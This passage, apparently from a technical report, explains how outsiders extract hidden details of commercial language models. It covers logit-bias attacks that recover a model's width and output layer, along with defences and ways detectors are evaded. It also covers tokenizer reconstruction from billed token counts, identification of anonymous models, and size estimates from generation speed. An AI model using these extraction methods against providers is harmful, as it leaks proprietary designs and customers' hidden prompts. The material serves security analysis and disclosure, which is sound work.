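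Customers who can set the temperature can still estimate the differences between tokens' logits by counting how often each token appears. Suppose a token's logit is 10 below that of the most probable token. At temperature 1, the model writes it about once for every e¹⁰ ≈ 22,000 times it writes the top token. Temperature divides the logits, so at temperature 2 the ratio is one to e⁵ ≈ 150. Fixing the temperature at 1 therefore means customers need many more samples to observe rare tokens.

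Developers could replace logit bias with a block-list, which would let customers ban tokens but not promote them. This would preserve the most common use of logit bias, and Carlini's team wrote that it would prevent their attack.

That seems too optimistic if the API calculates logprobs after applying the ban. Banning token t spreads its probability p over the remaining tokens, so the top token's logprob rises from y to y′, and

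p = 1 − exp(y − y′)

If banning token t raises the top token's probability from 50% to 62.5%, then t had a probability of 1 − 0.5/0.625 = 20%. The team's attack works the same way, but with a bias of 0 or −1 instead of minus infinity. A block-list is safe only if the API returns no logprobs or calculates them before the ban. Even without logprobs, a customer could set the temperature to zero and ban each top token in turn to learn the order of the tokens, though not the gaps between their logits.

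Forbidding logit bias and logprobs in the same request affects only customers who use both at once. The attack still works without logprobs, but it needs 3.7 queries per logit, so measuring a width of 4,096 would take about 92 million queries instead of 6.25 million.

Carlini's team also calculated how few queries per logit a better attack could need. OpenAI let a customer bias at most 300 tokens at once, and the reply identifies one of them, so each query yields at most log₂ 300 ≈ 8.2 bits of information. If a logit can lie anywhere in a range of 100, recording it to 18 binary places takes about 6.6 + 18 = 24.6 bits, or at least three queries. The true minimum may be lower because real logits are not spread evenly over the range, but the existing attack's 3.7 queries per logit is already close to this bound.

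OpenAI's March 2024 change has much the same effect, and the same leak remains wherever logit bias still affects the output. Finlayson and colleagues add that the first full measurement costs the most. Once someone has collected d full outputs, they can reconstruct any further output from just d logits. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a hidden dimension d of 4,096, that makes each new output about 24 times cheaper. Anyone could publish the initial measurement for others to use, and it would remain valid until the developer changed the output matrix.

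Adding enough noise to the logits prevents the attack but also makes the outputs less useful. The noise has to stay the same when a customer repeats a prompt, or averaging the answers would remove it. Carlini's team tested this kind of noise on GPT-2, ada and babbage and measured the error in the recovered output matrix. Noise seems to protect the matrix better than the width, since Khilar could still determine the width of a toy model when the noise was about as large as the logits.

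**Limiting queries with logit bias.** If each query reveals five logits, a cap of 800 queries per prompt limits a customer to 4,000 logits for that prompt. The measured rank then cannot exceed 4,000, so if the model is wider than that, the customer learns only that its width is at least 4,000.

A cap set just below each model's width would reveal the width, so the developer would need a cap unrelated to it. The developer would also have to record how often every prompt appears. An attacker could split the queries among many accounts, and counting across accounts means pooling customers' prompts, which creates a privacy risk.

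The developer could look for query patterns typical of an attack, without removing features for other customers. Researchers have proposed such detectors for earlier model-stealing attacks, but Carlini's team notes that attackers can often evade them. Detection would be harder still for small attacks, such as measuring ada's width, which cost $1.

Carlini's team suggests changing the output layer by splitting it in two, with a nonlinear function in between. The vector between the two parts must be longer than the vocabulary, or the attack would recover that vector's length instead of the model's width. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the last matrix alone would have more than 10 billion weights, compared with about 410 million in an ordinary output matrix for a model of width 4,096.

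Finlayson and colleagues point to existing designs that avoid the problem, including models that read and write single bytes. There are only 256 possible bytes, far fewer than the hidden dimension of a large model, so the logits can take any combination of values and an attacker can't infer the hidden dimension from their rank. Switching to such a design would stop the attack completely, but the developer would have to train a new model.

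A developer can disguise a model's width after training by adding fake dimensions. Carlini's team made GPT-2 Small look 1,024 wide by attaching extra columns to its output matrix, perpendicular to the real ones, and feeding them random noise. The columns were large enough to look real but too small to materially affect the model's predictions.

As with noise on the logits, the random numbers would have to stay the same each time a prompt is repeated, or averaging would remove the fake dimensions. Because these dimensions can only make a model look wider than it is, an attacker who suspects them still learns the model's maximum width.

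### Whether to keep these outputs

Finlayson and colleagues wanted providers to treat the leak as a feature rather than patch it, because it lets customers check what they are paying for. The set of outputs a model can produce works as a signature. If the outputs change but the signature does not, the developer has probably edited a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. A new signature suggests full retraining. The same test could expose a company that sells access to someone else's open model in breach of its license.

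They also considered the harm small. Knowing the width does not let a competitor recover the exact output matrix or improve its own model. Full outputs can help someone copy a model or reconstruct a hidden prompt, but people could already do both. The new methods only make these attacks more efficient.

The paper by Carlini and colleagues comes closest to stating the developers' case for the restrictions. Nine of its fourteen authors worked at Google DeepMind and one at OpenAI. They argue that the width hints at a model's total size, that the recovered layer might help other attacks, and that later work might extract more of the model. But they also write that learning the layer appears to have "no immediate practical consequences", and they leave open whether this kind of theft is more dangerous than distillation, in which a competitor trains a cheaper model to imitate the outputs of a better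 one.

Morris and colleagues showed how to reconstruct hidden prompts from a model's output probabilities, which gives developers a separate reason to restrict access to those probabilities. The prompts often belong to businesses that build products on the API, so the restriction protects customers' secrets as well as the developer's own.

Finlayson and colleagues argue persuasively that knowing a model's width is of little use to a competitor. Developers have a stronger case for withholding full outputs, which help with distillation and prompt recovery. Returning only 20 unbiased logprobs is a reasonable compromise, because it still shows customers how confident the model is in each token. However, it prevents the signature check, which needs more logprobs from a single output than the model has hidden dimensions. Customers of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't get even these 20 logprobs.

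## Identifying the tokenizer

Developers can withhold logprobs, but they charge by the token, so they still report how many tokens each request used. These counts depend on the tokenizer, and outsiders have used them to trace anonymous models to their developers and to reconstruct much of the private vocabulary of Anthropic's Claude models.

### How byte-pair encoding builds a vocabulary

Most language models use a tokenizer based on byte-pair encoding (BPE). The developer trains the tokenizer on a sample of text before training the model. Each byte starts as its own token. The training program counts every pair of neighboring tokens, merges the most frequent pair into a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches the size the developer wants. *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer* (Karpathy and Turgutlu, 2025) builds a BPE tokenizer step by step in code.

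Suppose the sample contains "he" six times, "hell" five times and "ball" four times. The pair h-e appears 11 times and the pair l-l appears 9 times, so the first merge creates "he" and the second creates "ll". The pair he-ll now appears five times, more than any other, so the third merge creates "hell". The tokenizer applies these merges in the same order to any new text, so a longer string can have fewer tokens than a shorter one. It turns "hell" into one token but "hel" into two, "he" and "l", because no merge created "hel".

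A different sample would have led to different merges. Developers also choose the vocabulary size and the rules for splitting text before merging, such as whether to separate every digit. GPT-4's tokenizer, cl100k_base, has 100,277 tokens and its successor, o200k_base, has 200,019, according to the University of New Mexico. So two developers are very unlikely to arrive at the same vocabulary independently.

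Developers also tend to keep a tokenizer for years. The software company PlayCode compared the token counts that OpenAI billed for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol with counts from o200k_base, a tokenizer OpenAI has published. The counts matched exactly for all three models.

### Counting tokens

Ordinary English is a poor test for telling tokenizers apart. The University of New Mexico's example, a request to buy a train ticket to Tokyo, is 13 tokens long with the GPT-4, GPT-5 and Claude tokenizers. Long numbers, emoji, repeated letters and non-Latin scripts distinguish tokenizers better.

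The token count an API reports also includes hidden tokens, such as the developer's instructions, so the customer has to compare two requests. If "Hello" uses 2,014 tokens and "Hello elephant" uses 2,018, the extra word accounts for four tokens. The customer can then count the same word with published tokenizers and see which also give four.

In *Identifying Pony Alpha*, the developer davedean (2026) applied this method to an anonymous model on OpenRouter, a marketplace that offers many companies' models through one API. The table shows seven of the 17 test strings.

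| Test string | Pony Alpha | GLM-4 | Qwen 2.5 | DeepSeek V3 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The quick brown fox…" | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 123456789012345 | 9 | 9 | 15 | 5 | 5 |
| Привет мир | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 中文测试文本示例 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| The end-of-text marker of Qwen and GLM | 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| Two markers that open a GLM prompt | 2 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| Three animal emoji | 7 | 9 | 3 | 8 | 9 |
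| **Matches over all 17 strings** | | 16 | 11 | 10 | 10 |

GLM is the model family of Zhipu, a Beijing company now called Z.ai. Control markers make good tests because a tokenizer that includes one counts it as a single token, while others break it into several. The 16 matches are weaker evidence than they appear, since six of the strings gave the same count with all four tokenizers. Only two strings, the long number and GLM's opening markers, matched GLM-4 alone. Those two matches are still hard to explain unless the model used a GLM tokenizer. davedean attributed the mismatch on the emoji to a small update of that tokenizer.

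The same subtraction can reveal the individual tokens of an unpublished tokenizer. Anthropic offers an endpoint that returns the number of input tokens in a message without generating an answer. The technical report *Reverse-Engineering an Offline Estimator for Anthropic's Token Counter* used this endpoint to test strings one by one. A message containing only "a" returned 8, so seven tokens came from the frame around the message. The Claude tokenizer splits "hel" into two tokens but encodes "hell" as one, so the endpoint returns 9 and 8. Separately, "hel" and "l" have 2 + 1 = 3 tokens, but "hell" has only one, so that token must span the boundary between "hel" and "l".

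Repeating this at every position in a string locates its token boundaries. The paper claims that the counts are equal if and only if the cut falls on a boundary, but they can also be equal when it doesn't. If a tokenizer merges "ab" before "bc", it splits "abc" into "ab" and "c". Cutting after the "a" gives "a" and "bc", which is also two tokens, although the real boundary is after the "b".

The frame added seven tokens before a letter but eight before a digit, so the researchers first rejected about 1,000 genuine tokens, mostly three-digit numbers. The endpoint also ignored newlines at the end of a message, which made 683 strings falsely look like single tokens. The researchers fixed both problems by placing a section sign (§) on each side of the test string and subtracting the count for two section signs alone.

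The researchers tested 276,640 candidates and confirmed 36,495 tokens. About 93% of these came from other companies' published vocabularies, including about 29,000 from GPT-4's. Their offline estimator picks the longest known token at each position. Its counts were within about 1% of Anthropic's on English prose and 4 to 5% on code, and were nearly always too high because some tokens were missing from its list.

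A later reconstruction, Sander Land's *ctok* (2026), is much more accurate. It exactly reproduced Anthropic's token counts on two test sets not used to build it: 250 documents of code and a benchmark covering 22 programming languages. Land found 48,813 vocabulary entries for Claude 3 through Opus 4.6, and 15,283 for the vocabulary that Anthropic introduced with Opus 4.7 and kept for Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 and Fable 5.

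Land's results also show why a single raw count can mislead. The API counts 10 tokens for "hello, world" on both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8, although the two models use different vocabularies. Opus 4.6 uses three tokens for the text and seven for the frame, while Opus 4.8 uses four and six. Opus 4.7 has the same vocabulary as Opus 4.8 but returns 15, because its frame has 11 tokens.

Two tokenizers can produce the same counts but work differently, because different splits of a text can have the same number of tokens. Land therefore claims only to reproduce the counts. In the earlier reconstruction, half the tokens begin with a space, whereas Land's program adds invisible markers for word boundaries and capital letters, then looks for the split with the fewest tokens. Ordinary BPE sometimes uses more tokens than necessary, but Land's program never produced a count below Anthropic's in more than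 two million recorded texts for each vocabulary. Claude's tokenizer may therefore not be ordinary BPE.

Developers could try to hide the tokenizer by padding the token counts they report. A customer can remove a constant addition by subtracting one count from another. Rounding counts up to a multiple of 64 would hide the token count of a single word, but a customer could send a thousand copies of the word, separated by a character that does not merge with it. The rounding would then add less than a tenth of a token per copy. Padding would also mean charging customers for tokens they did not use.

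Companies that resell models are a bigger source of error. DeutschlandGPT's *Count message tokens* describes an endpoint that uses the same format as Anthropic's but returns a local approximation for every model, including Claude, without ever calling the provider's tokenizer. Probing it would reveal DeutschlandGPT's formula rather than Claude's vocabulary.

### Reading tokens from a streamed answer

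Claude's API returns no logprobs, which would show the text of each token, but it streams answers. In *The Worst (But Only) Claude 3 Tokenizer* (2024), Rando and Tramèr asked the model to repeat a string and recorded the pieces the API streamed back.

They first checked whether the server was sending whole words. When they had Claude repeat "asdfasdfasdf", the answer arrived in several pieces. Then they limited the length of the answer. With a maximum of one token Claude wrote "as", and with a maximum of two it wrote "asdf", so the pieces lined up with the tokens. They also compared the number of pieces with the number of output tokens billed. The billed number was always three higher, which they thought might be due to start and end markers.

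They did not report an accuracy rate, but judged the result "very likely a close approximation". The method depends on the model copying the text faithfully. The model can also write a word using different tokens from those the tokenizer would produce when reading it, so the streamed pieces may not match the input counts. Every test also uses paid output tokens, whereas Anthropic's counting endpoint doesn't charge per call.

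Trackr.Live notes that some servers combine several tokens into each piece of a streamed answer to save network traffic. A customer who mistook each piece for one token would overestimate the length of the tokens. The customer can avoid this by limiting the answer to one token, then two, then three, because the limit applies to tokens however the server packages them. This takes one request per token. The time between pieces gives separate information about how the developer serves the model.

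### Glitch tokens

A developer may train the tokenizer on different text from the model. If a string was common in the tokenizer's sample but almost absent from the model's training data, the vocabulary contains a token the model has barely learned to use, called a glitch token. In June 2023, Willison, a software developer, reported that when asked to repeat " davidjl" with a leading space, GPT-4 wrote things like "jndl" or "JDL". The string is a single token in GPT-4's vocabulary and probably comes from the name of a Reddit user with more than 160,000 posts in a forum devoted to counting.

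Glitch tokens distinguish one vocabulary from another because a string causes the failure only if the vocabulary contains it as a single token. The post *SmartyHeaderCode* explains that the strings that confused GPT-2 and GPT-3 did not cause the same failures in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which use a different tokenizer. The post's title is one of the strings that the newer models could not repeat.

Finding such tokens systematically requires a model's weights, but an open model with the same vocabulary can stand in for a closed one. *Secret Tokens, Secret Trouble* took candidates from open models that share OpenAI's tokenizer and tried them on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Every OpenAI model tested mishandled many of them. *Problematic Tokens* (2024) found that GPT-4o, which has a newer tokenizer, has more trouble with long Chinese tokens than GPT-4 does.

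A distinctive failure on a particular string is good evidence that a model uses a particular vocabulary. The absence of such a failure proves little, because the developer may have trained the model on more examples of the string or filtered it out of requests. Token counts are a better test because they do not depend on what the model has learned.

### Image charges

Models that accept pictures typically cut them into square patches and turn each patch, or a small group of neighboring patches, into one token. Suppose an API counts one token for every square of 28 by 28 pixels, including incomplete squares. A picture of 1,120 by 560 pixels has 40 columns and 20 rows, so it uses 800 tokens. Making it one pixel wider adds a column and raises the count to 820. A customer who kept widening the picture would see the count rise by 20 every 28 pixels and could infer the size of the squares.

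The API shrinks images that exceed a maximum resolution, so the token charge for a large image reveals that maximum. For *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons* (2026), Willison submitted an image of 3,456 by 2,234 pixels to Anthropic's token-counting endpoint, which returned 3.01 times as many tokens for Opus 4.7 as for Opus 4.6. Anthropic had announced that Opus 4.7 accepts images of up to about 3.75 megapixels, more than three times the earlier limit. The test image has 7.7 megapixels, which is above both limits. The increase is therefore about what the higher limit would produce if each token still covered the same area, so it gives no sign of a change in patch size.

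Steps in the price of an image as its size increases are only a hint about the model's design. A developer can charge a flat rate per image or calculate the price from the image's area, in which case there are no steps. If the model combines neighboring patches before passing them on, the steps give the size of the combined square instead of the original patch.

### Anonymous models

Developers sometimes release a new model under a false name to collect feedback before the launch. Outsiders can test these methods on such a model, then check their results when its identity becomes public.

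An early case was gpt2-chatbot, which appeared on 29 April 2024 on the LMSYS Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models. In *My notes on gpt2-chatbot*, Willison (2024) thought it looked like a preview of a new model and noticed that it seemed to know more obscure facts than GPT-4 Turbo. On 8 May, Willison (2024) reported in *gpt2-chatbot confirmed as OpenAI* that a request over the rate limit had returned an error message with details of OpenAI's API platform, which confirmed that the model came from OpenAI.

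The tokenizer played a larger part in identifying Quasar Alpha, which OpenRouter released on 3 April 2025 as a coding model from an unnamed laboratory. A Reddit user found that it mistranslated the Chinese phrase "给主人留下些什么吧". This phrase is a single token in o200k_base, number 177431, and users had already reported the same problem with GPT-4o. 16x Prompt counted this as evidence that OpenAI had made the model, but warned that another laboratory might use the same tokenizer or that software between the user and the model might have caused the error. DewFlow AI's *Mystery Solved* (2025) reported on 14 April that Quasar Alpha was a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

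Pony Alpha appeared on 6 February 2026. Users guessed that it was a version of DeepSeek, Grok or Claude, according to Hugging Face's *GLM-5*. Two days later, davedean published the token counts in the table above and concluded that Pony Alpha was probably Zhipu's unreleased GLM-5. Zhipu confirmed this on 12 February, according to GMT8 Press' *Wisepilot open-sourced GLM-5, confirming its previous anonymous appearance on OpenRouter* (2026).

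People have guessed wrong without the tokenizer. In March 2026, many people thought that another OpenRouter model, Hunter Alpha, was DeepSeek's, but it belonged to Xiaomi. Intelligibberish's *Hunter and Healer Alpha* (2026) listed the reasons for the guess, including the model's description of itself as Chinese, a training cutoff that matched DeepSeek's chatbot, and specifications similar to those rumored for DeepSeek V4.

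Because of Hunter Alpha, some users wrongly suspected that Xiaomi had also made the next anonymous model, Ox Alpha, which appeared on 20 August 2026. Their suspicion also rested on a tokenizer error that resembled one in Xiaomi's MiMo 2.5 model. 凤凰网's *又蹭牛来！神秘大模型Ox Alpha匿名上线* (2026) reported the next day that another user had run 11 token-counting tests on ten models. Ox Alpha's counts matched those of Zhipu's GLM on all 11 tests, and no other developer's model matched on more than four. One test with numbers used 29 tokens on Ox Alpha and GLM but 98 on DeepSeek.

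The research firm CTGT also published a match on all 11 of its tests, which included Thai, Korean, Arabic and emoji. According to The Next Web's *The stealth model that beat DeepSeek belongs to Zhipu*, Ox Alpha also returned the same unusual error message as GLM models on Z.ai's servers and, like them, rejected temperatures above 1.0. Z.ai confirmed on 26 August that Ox Alpha was a preview of GLM-5.3-Flash.

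Tokenizer evidence pointed to the right developer for Quasar Alpha, Pony Alpha and Ox Alpha before the developers identified themselves. Three cases are too few to estimate an error rate, and people are more likely to write about correct guesses. The conflicting clue about Ox Alpha suggests that a series of exact counts deserves more trust than a single odd error.

### What a tokenizer match proves

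When two models' token counts agree on many well-chosen strings, their vocabularies are almost certainly identical, or one is a slight revision of the other. This usually identifies the developer, but anyone can adopt a published tokenizer, and a company that fine-tunes another company's open model normally keeps that model's vocabulary.

A tokenizer match does not show that two models share weights or have similar sizes. GLM-5 has 744 billion parameters, with 40 billion active per token, according to Norman's *The Open-Source Model That Fooled Everyone*. GLM-5.3-Flash has 320 billion, with 18 billion active, according to News Anyway's *Z.ai Ox Alpha Model's Secret Run Breaks OpenRouter Records* (2026). The 11 counting tests that linked Ox Alpha to the GLM-5 family could not show that it was less than half the size of GLM-5. OpenAI has likewise used o200k_base for several generations, so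 token counts can't distinguish GPT-5.1 from GPT-5.6 Sol. Separating models with the same tokenizer requires statistical comparisons of their answers.

The size of the vocabulary does give the number of rows in the output matrix, but not the hidden dimension.

A change of tokenizer suggests that the developer trained a new model from scratch. A model learns a separate vector for each token, and its other layers learn to work with those vectors, so replacing the vocabulary makes much of that learning useless. Opus 4.7 is a recent example of a changed tokenizer. On 16 April 2026, kb.iter.ca recorded that a string of 80,000 letters "x" used 80,011 tokens. Subtracting the 11-token frame that Land measured leaves one token per letter, whereas the previous tokenizer grouped the letters in fours. Willison found that Opus 4.7 used 1.46 times as many tokens as Opus 4.6 for one text, which is above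 the range of 1.0 to 1.35 that Anthropic had given.

A new pretraining run is the most likely explanation for a change that large, but token counts cannot confirm it. A developer could instead keep most of an existing model, replace its token vectors and output matrix, and continue training until it adapted to the new vocabulary. An unchanged tokenizer is even weaker evidence that the model is the same, since a developer can train a new model with the old vocabulary.

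## Estimating size from generation speed

Token counts could not distinguish GLM-5 from GLM-5.3-Flash, which is less than half the size of GLM-5. Generation speed might distinguish them, because the chips running a larger model must fetch more numbers from memory for every token. A customer can measure speed by streaming a long answer and dividing the number of output tokens by the time elapsed after the first one arrives. Turning the result into a parameter count is harder, since the customer doesn't know which chips the developer uses or how many.

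### The time it takes to read the weights

GPUs, the chips that run most language models, keep the weights in a large main memory. Their processor cores can hold only a small part of a model at once, so they read the active weights from memory again for each new token. They also read the KV cache of every conversation in the batch. This sets a minimum time for each step:

time per token ≥ (bytes of active weights + bytes of KV cache) / memory bandwidth

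Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes a chip can read from its memory per second. Finn's *Inference Arithmetic* uses it to calculate the maximum speed of Llama 70B, stored at one byte per weight. The weights take up 69.3 GB, and the caches of 64 simultaneous users add 16.1 GB. Each step reads all of this and generates one token per user. At 6.7 TB per second, about the bandwidth of two Nvidia H100 chips, a step takes at least 12.75 milliseconds, so no user can get more than 78 tokens per second.

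Real systems fall short of the bound. *LLMs or Naive Bayes?* (2026) reports a test on OLMo-2-1B, an open model with 1.48 billion parameters, running on a consumer GPU. The model ran at 200 passes per second, 63% of the 316 that the bound allowed. The paper says batches larger than eight brought no improvement because reading the weights remained the bottleneck, but that explanation is doubtful, since all the users in a batch share one reading of the weights. For larger servers running Llama 70B, Finn cites benchmarks in which total output reached 20% to 50% of the theoretical peak. Treating a measured speed as the bound will therefore overestimate the model's size, perhaps by a factor of two to five.

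Batching adds a second limit, the time needed for arithmetic. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, considers a dense model with N weights of p bytes each, a batch of b users, and a chip that reads B bytes and performs C operations per second:

time per token = max(pN / B, 2Nb / C)

Each weight requires one multiplication and one addition per user, which explains the 2. Reading and arithmetic overlap, so the slower one determines the time. With Finn's numbers, arithmetic becomes slower than reading at about 295 users. Below that, extra users slow the others down only through their KV caches.

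Those caches can be very large when prompts are long. Mistral Large 2, a dense model with 123 billion parameters, stores about 360 KB for every token of context. After a prompt of 100,000 tokens, it reads 36 GB of cache per user for each new token, compared with 244 GB of weights. With more than about seven such users, reading the caches takes longer than reading the weights. DeepSeek-V3 stores only about 60 KB per token because it uses a different form of attention. A speed test meant to reveal size should therefore use short prompts.

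Batching also complicates the difference between active and total parameters. In a mixture of experts, each user's token may need different experts, and the chips have to read all of them. If the model sends each token through one expert in s, and the choices are random, a batch of b users needs on average this fraction of the expert weights:

1 − (1 − 1/s)ᵇ

In the earlier example, with 800 billion parameters in the experts and one expert in sixteen active, generating a token for one user requires reading 50 billion expert parameters. Eight users together need about 323 billion, and 64 users need about 787 billion, nearly the whole model. The arithmetic per token still involves only 50 billion. Providers can compensate by spreading the experts across many chips, each of which reads only its own share, and Erdil finds that this requires much less communication than splitting a dense model.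 Speed is therefore usually taken to indicate active parameters, but a large total can still slow a model down if the provider uses too few chips.

### Why more chips help only up to a point

Two chips that each hold half the weights can read them in half the time. If adding chips always helped this much, a provider could run a model of any size at any speed, and we couldn't infer size from speed. The gains stop because the chips have to combine their partial results several times per layer, and each exchange takes at least a fixed time, however little data the chips send.

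Erdil's simplified model assumes four exchanges per layer and one microsecond for each hop between chips, with the number of hops growing as the square root of the number of chips. For L layers and G chips, with a batch small enough that arithmetic is not the bottleneck,

time per token = 8L(√G − 1) microseconds + pN / (GB)

The table shows this calculation for a 70-billion-parameter model with 80 layers and 16-bit weights, running on H100s that each read 3.3 TB per second. The first row is hypothetical because the weights would not fit in one chip's 80 GB of memory.

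| Chips | Reading the weights | Exchanges between chips | Total per token | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.4 ms | 0 ms | 42.4 ms | 24 |
| 8 | 5.3 ms | 1.2 ms | 6.5 ms | 154 |
| 26 | 1.6 ms | 2.6 ms | 4.3 ms | 235 |
| 100 | 0.4 ms | 5.8 ms | 6.2 ms | 162 |

Speed peaks at 26 chips, and adding more makes the model slower. When the best number of chips is large, the shortest possible time is approximately

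t ≈ 3 × (4L × 1 microsecond)^(2/3) × (pN / B)^(1/3)

Bandwidth appears under a cube root, so doubling it raises the speed by only 26%. The parameter count N is also under a cube root, but larger models tend to have more layers and therefore more exchanges. In the dense models that Erdil uses as a guide, the number of layers grows roughly as N^(1/4). The time per token grows with the number of layers to the power 2/3, which contributes a factor of N^(1/6). Multiplying this by N^(1/3) gives N^(1/2), so the time per token grows roughly with the square root of the parameter count.

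*Inference Economics of Language Models*, the research institute Epoch AI's summary of Erdil's paper, gives the rule of thumb that the speed at which a provider can run a dense model scales with the inverse square root of its parameter count and the cube root of the chips' memory bandwidth.

Measurements from several kinds of chip fit these rules surprisingly well. Google's PaLM models with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters took at best 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token. Scaling up from the smallest, the square-root rule predicts 11 and 33 milliseconds for the other two, while a time proportional to size would give 31 and 270. Llama 3 8B ran at about 400 tokens per second, from which the rule predicts 135 for a 70-billion-parameter model and 56 for one with 405 billion. Erdil found both predictions consistent with the speeds of the leading providers on Nvidia hardware in 2024. The cube-root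 rule for bandwidth also fits. Groq, which designs its own chips, has about 24 times the memory bandwidth of an H100, so the rule predicts 2.9 times the speed. Groq was two to three times as fast as the fastest Nvidia-based provider.

Erdil warns against making too much of this agreement. The simplified model leaves out several effects that should slow large models further, and they seem to cancel out in practice. The rule also describes the fastest speeds providers achieve, while a customer sees the speed the provider chooses to sell.

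### Half the size or a quarter

Suppose a host runs an open dense model with 200 billion parameters at 50 tokens per second and a closed model at 100. If speed is inversely proportional to size, as the bound for a fixed set of chips implies, the closed model has 100 billion active parameters. Under the square-root rule it has only 50 billion. In general,

size of closed model = size of open model × (open speed / closed speed)ᵏ

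where k is 1 for the linear rule and 2 for the square-root rule. The two answers move further apart as the speeds do. If the closed model ran ten times as fast as the open one, the linear rule would give 20 billion parameters and the square-root rule 2 billion. An open model of nearly the same speed is therefore the best reference.

The linear rule suits a provider that runs both models on the same number of chips and spends most of each step reading weights. The square-root rule suits a provider that chooses the number of chips for each model to make it as fast as possible. Real providers balance speed against cost, so speed can depend very little on size. At an efficient balance in Erdil's full model, Llama 3.1 405B runs at 61 tokens per second on 8 chips. GPT-4, with the much larger design that the research firm SemiAnalysis attributed to it in 2023, runs at the same speed on 100 chips,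 at about three and a half times the cost.

### Epoch AI's 2024 estimates

*Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, December 2024) argued that developers had reversed the trend toward larger models. GPT-4 Turbo generated at most about 55 tokens per second, while the November 2024 version of GPT-4o generated 100 to 150 and cost a third as much per output token. Erdil assumed the original GPT-4 had 1.8 trillion parameters, a figure OpenAI has not published, and calculated how fast and how cheaply Nvidia's H200 chips could run scaled-down copies of it. GPT-4o's speed and price were consistent with a copy about an eighth of the size, or roughly 200 billion parameters. Erdil said this estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

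Claude 3.5 Sonnet was slower than GPT-4o, at about 60 tokens per second, and more expensive. It also kept most of its speed with 100,000 tokens of context. Erdil guessed that it had about 400 billion parameters. This figure and the GPT-4o estimate are both total parameter counts, but they depend on an assumption about architecture. A scaled-down copy of GPT-4 would have the same ratio of total to active parameters as GPT-4, but GPT-4o might have a very different ratio.

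Erdil attributed the change mainly to the surge in use after GPT-4's release. Once running a model costs a developer as much as training it, a smaller model trained on more data becomes the better investment. Erdil did not expect models to keep shrinking, and gave an 80% chance that most next-generation models would have more parameters than GPT-4. Others soon used the article's chart to make their own estimates. One estimate put OpenAI's o1-mini, which generated 220 tokens per second, below 50 billion active parameters.

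### Comparing Claude Opus with open models on the same cloud

Later estimates replaced the theoretical calculation with a comparison between models on the same cloud platform. Amazon Bedrock and Google Vertex both run Claude models alongside open-weight models of known size. If a platform runs both on similar chips in a similar way, generation speed multiplied by bytes read per token should be about the same for each, and the unknown hardware details cancel out.

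A calculation posted in an online discussion estimated the size of Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, by comparing its speed on Bedrock with that of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b. gpt-oss-120b has 5.1 billion active parameters at about 4 bits each, so it reads 2.55 GB per token. According to OpenRouter, Bedrock ran it at 1,748 tokens per second, which implies an effective bandwidth of 4,457 GB per second. Bedrock ran Opus 4.5 at 57.37 tokens per second. At the same bandwidth, that speed implies 78 GB of active weights, which the post rounded to 80 GB. That is 80 billion active parameters at one byte each, or 160 billion at 4 bits.

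Another calculation compared Opus 4.6 with two open models on Google Vertex. Opus ran at 42 tokens per second, GLM 4.7 at 143 and Llama 3.3 70B at 70. GLM 4.7 has 32 billion active parameters, so Vertex processed 143 × 32 = 4,576 billion parameters per second. For Llama, the figure is 70 × 70 = 4,900 billion. Dividing each by 42 gives estimates of 109 and 117 billion active parameters for Opus 4.6. The estimate for Opus 4.5 was also about 100 billion.

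Both calculations use the linear rule. The table also shows the square-root rule's estimates for the same speeds, assuming the platform stores Claude at the same precision as the reference model.

| Comparison | Reference's active parameters | Speeds, reference and Claude | Linear rule | Square-root rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 and gpt-oss-120b, Bedrock | 5.1 billion | 1,748 and 57.37 | 155 billion | 4,700 billion |
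| Opus 4.6 and GLM 4.7, Vertex | 32 billion | 143 and 42 | 109 billion | 371 billion |
| Opus 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B, Vertex | 70 billion | 70 and 42 | 117 billion | 194 billion |

The estimate in the first row is as high as 4.7 trillion because the reference is thirty times as fast as the target. Llama 3.3 70B is the best of the three references because its speed is closest to Claude's, and its two estimates differ by a factor of only 1.7. The two open models on Vertex also allow a rough comparison of the two rules. Llama has 2.2 times as many active parameters as GLM, so the linear rule predicts that GLM will be 2.2 times as fast, and the square-root rule predicts 1.5. GLM is 2.0 times as fast, which is closer to the linear rule. This is weak evidence, because one model is dense and the other is a mixture of experts, and Google may run them differently.

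The assumption of similar chips is the most doubtful part of the method. *TPUv7* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025) reports that most of the training and inference infrastructure for Opus 4.5 is on Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. Open models on the same clouds may well run on Nvidia GPUs, in which case the hardware no longer cancels out of the comparison.

The reference speed on Bedrock, 1,748 tokens per second, also looks odd. Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks models and the companies hosting them, compared 14 hosts of gpt-oss-120b. Cerebras, which makes unusually fast specialized chips, came first with 1,778.7 tokens per second, and the runner-up reached only 741.7. Amazon would have nearly matched Cerebras. It may have used special hardware for this one model, or the measurement may be wrong. If Amazon's ordinary speed were 470 tokens per second, which ranked third, the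 same arithmetic would give Opus 4.5 only 21 GB of active weights.

A platform may also give some models more hardware than others. Participants in these discussions noted that Amazon ran the latest Opus and the cheaper Sonnet at about the same speed. Either the two have similar active sizes, or Amazon spreads Opus over more chips. Changes in speed over time are ambiguous for the same reason. Opus 4.5 ran about three times as fast as Opus 4. Some people took this as a sign that Anthropic had distilled the older model into a smaller one, while others thought the speedup came from Anthropic gaining access to enough of Amazon's newer Trainium systems.

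### How much other factors change the speed

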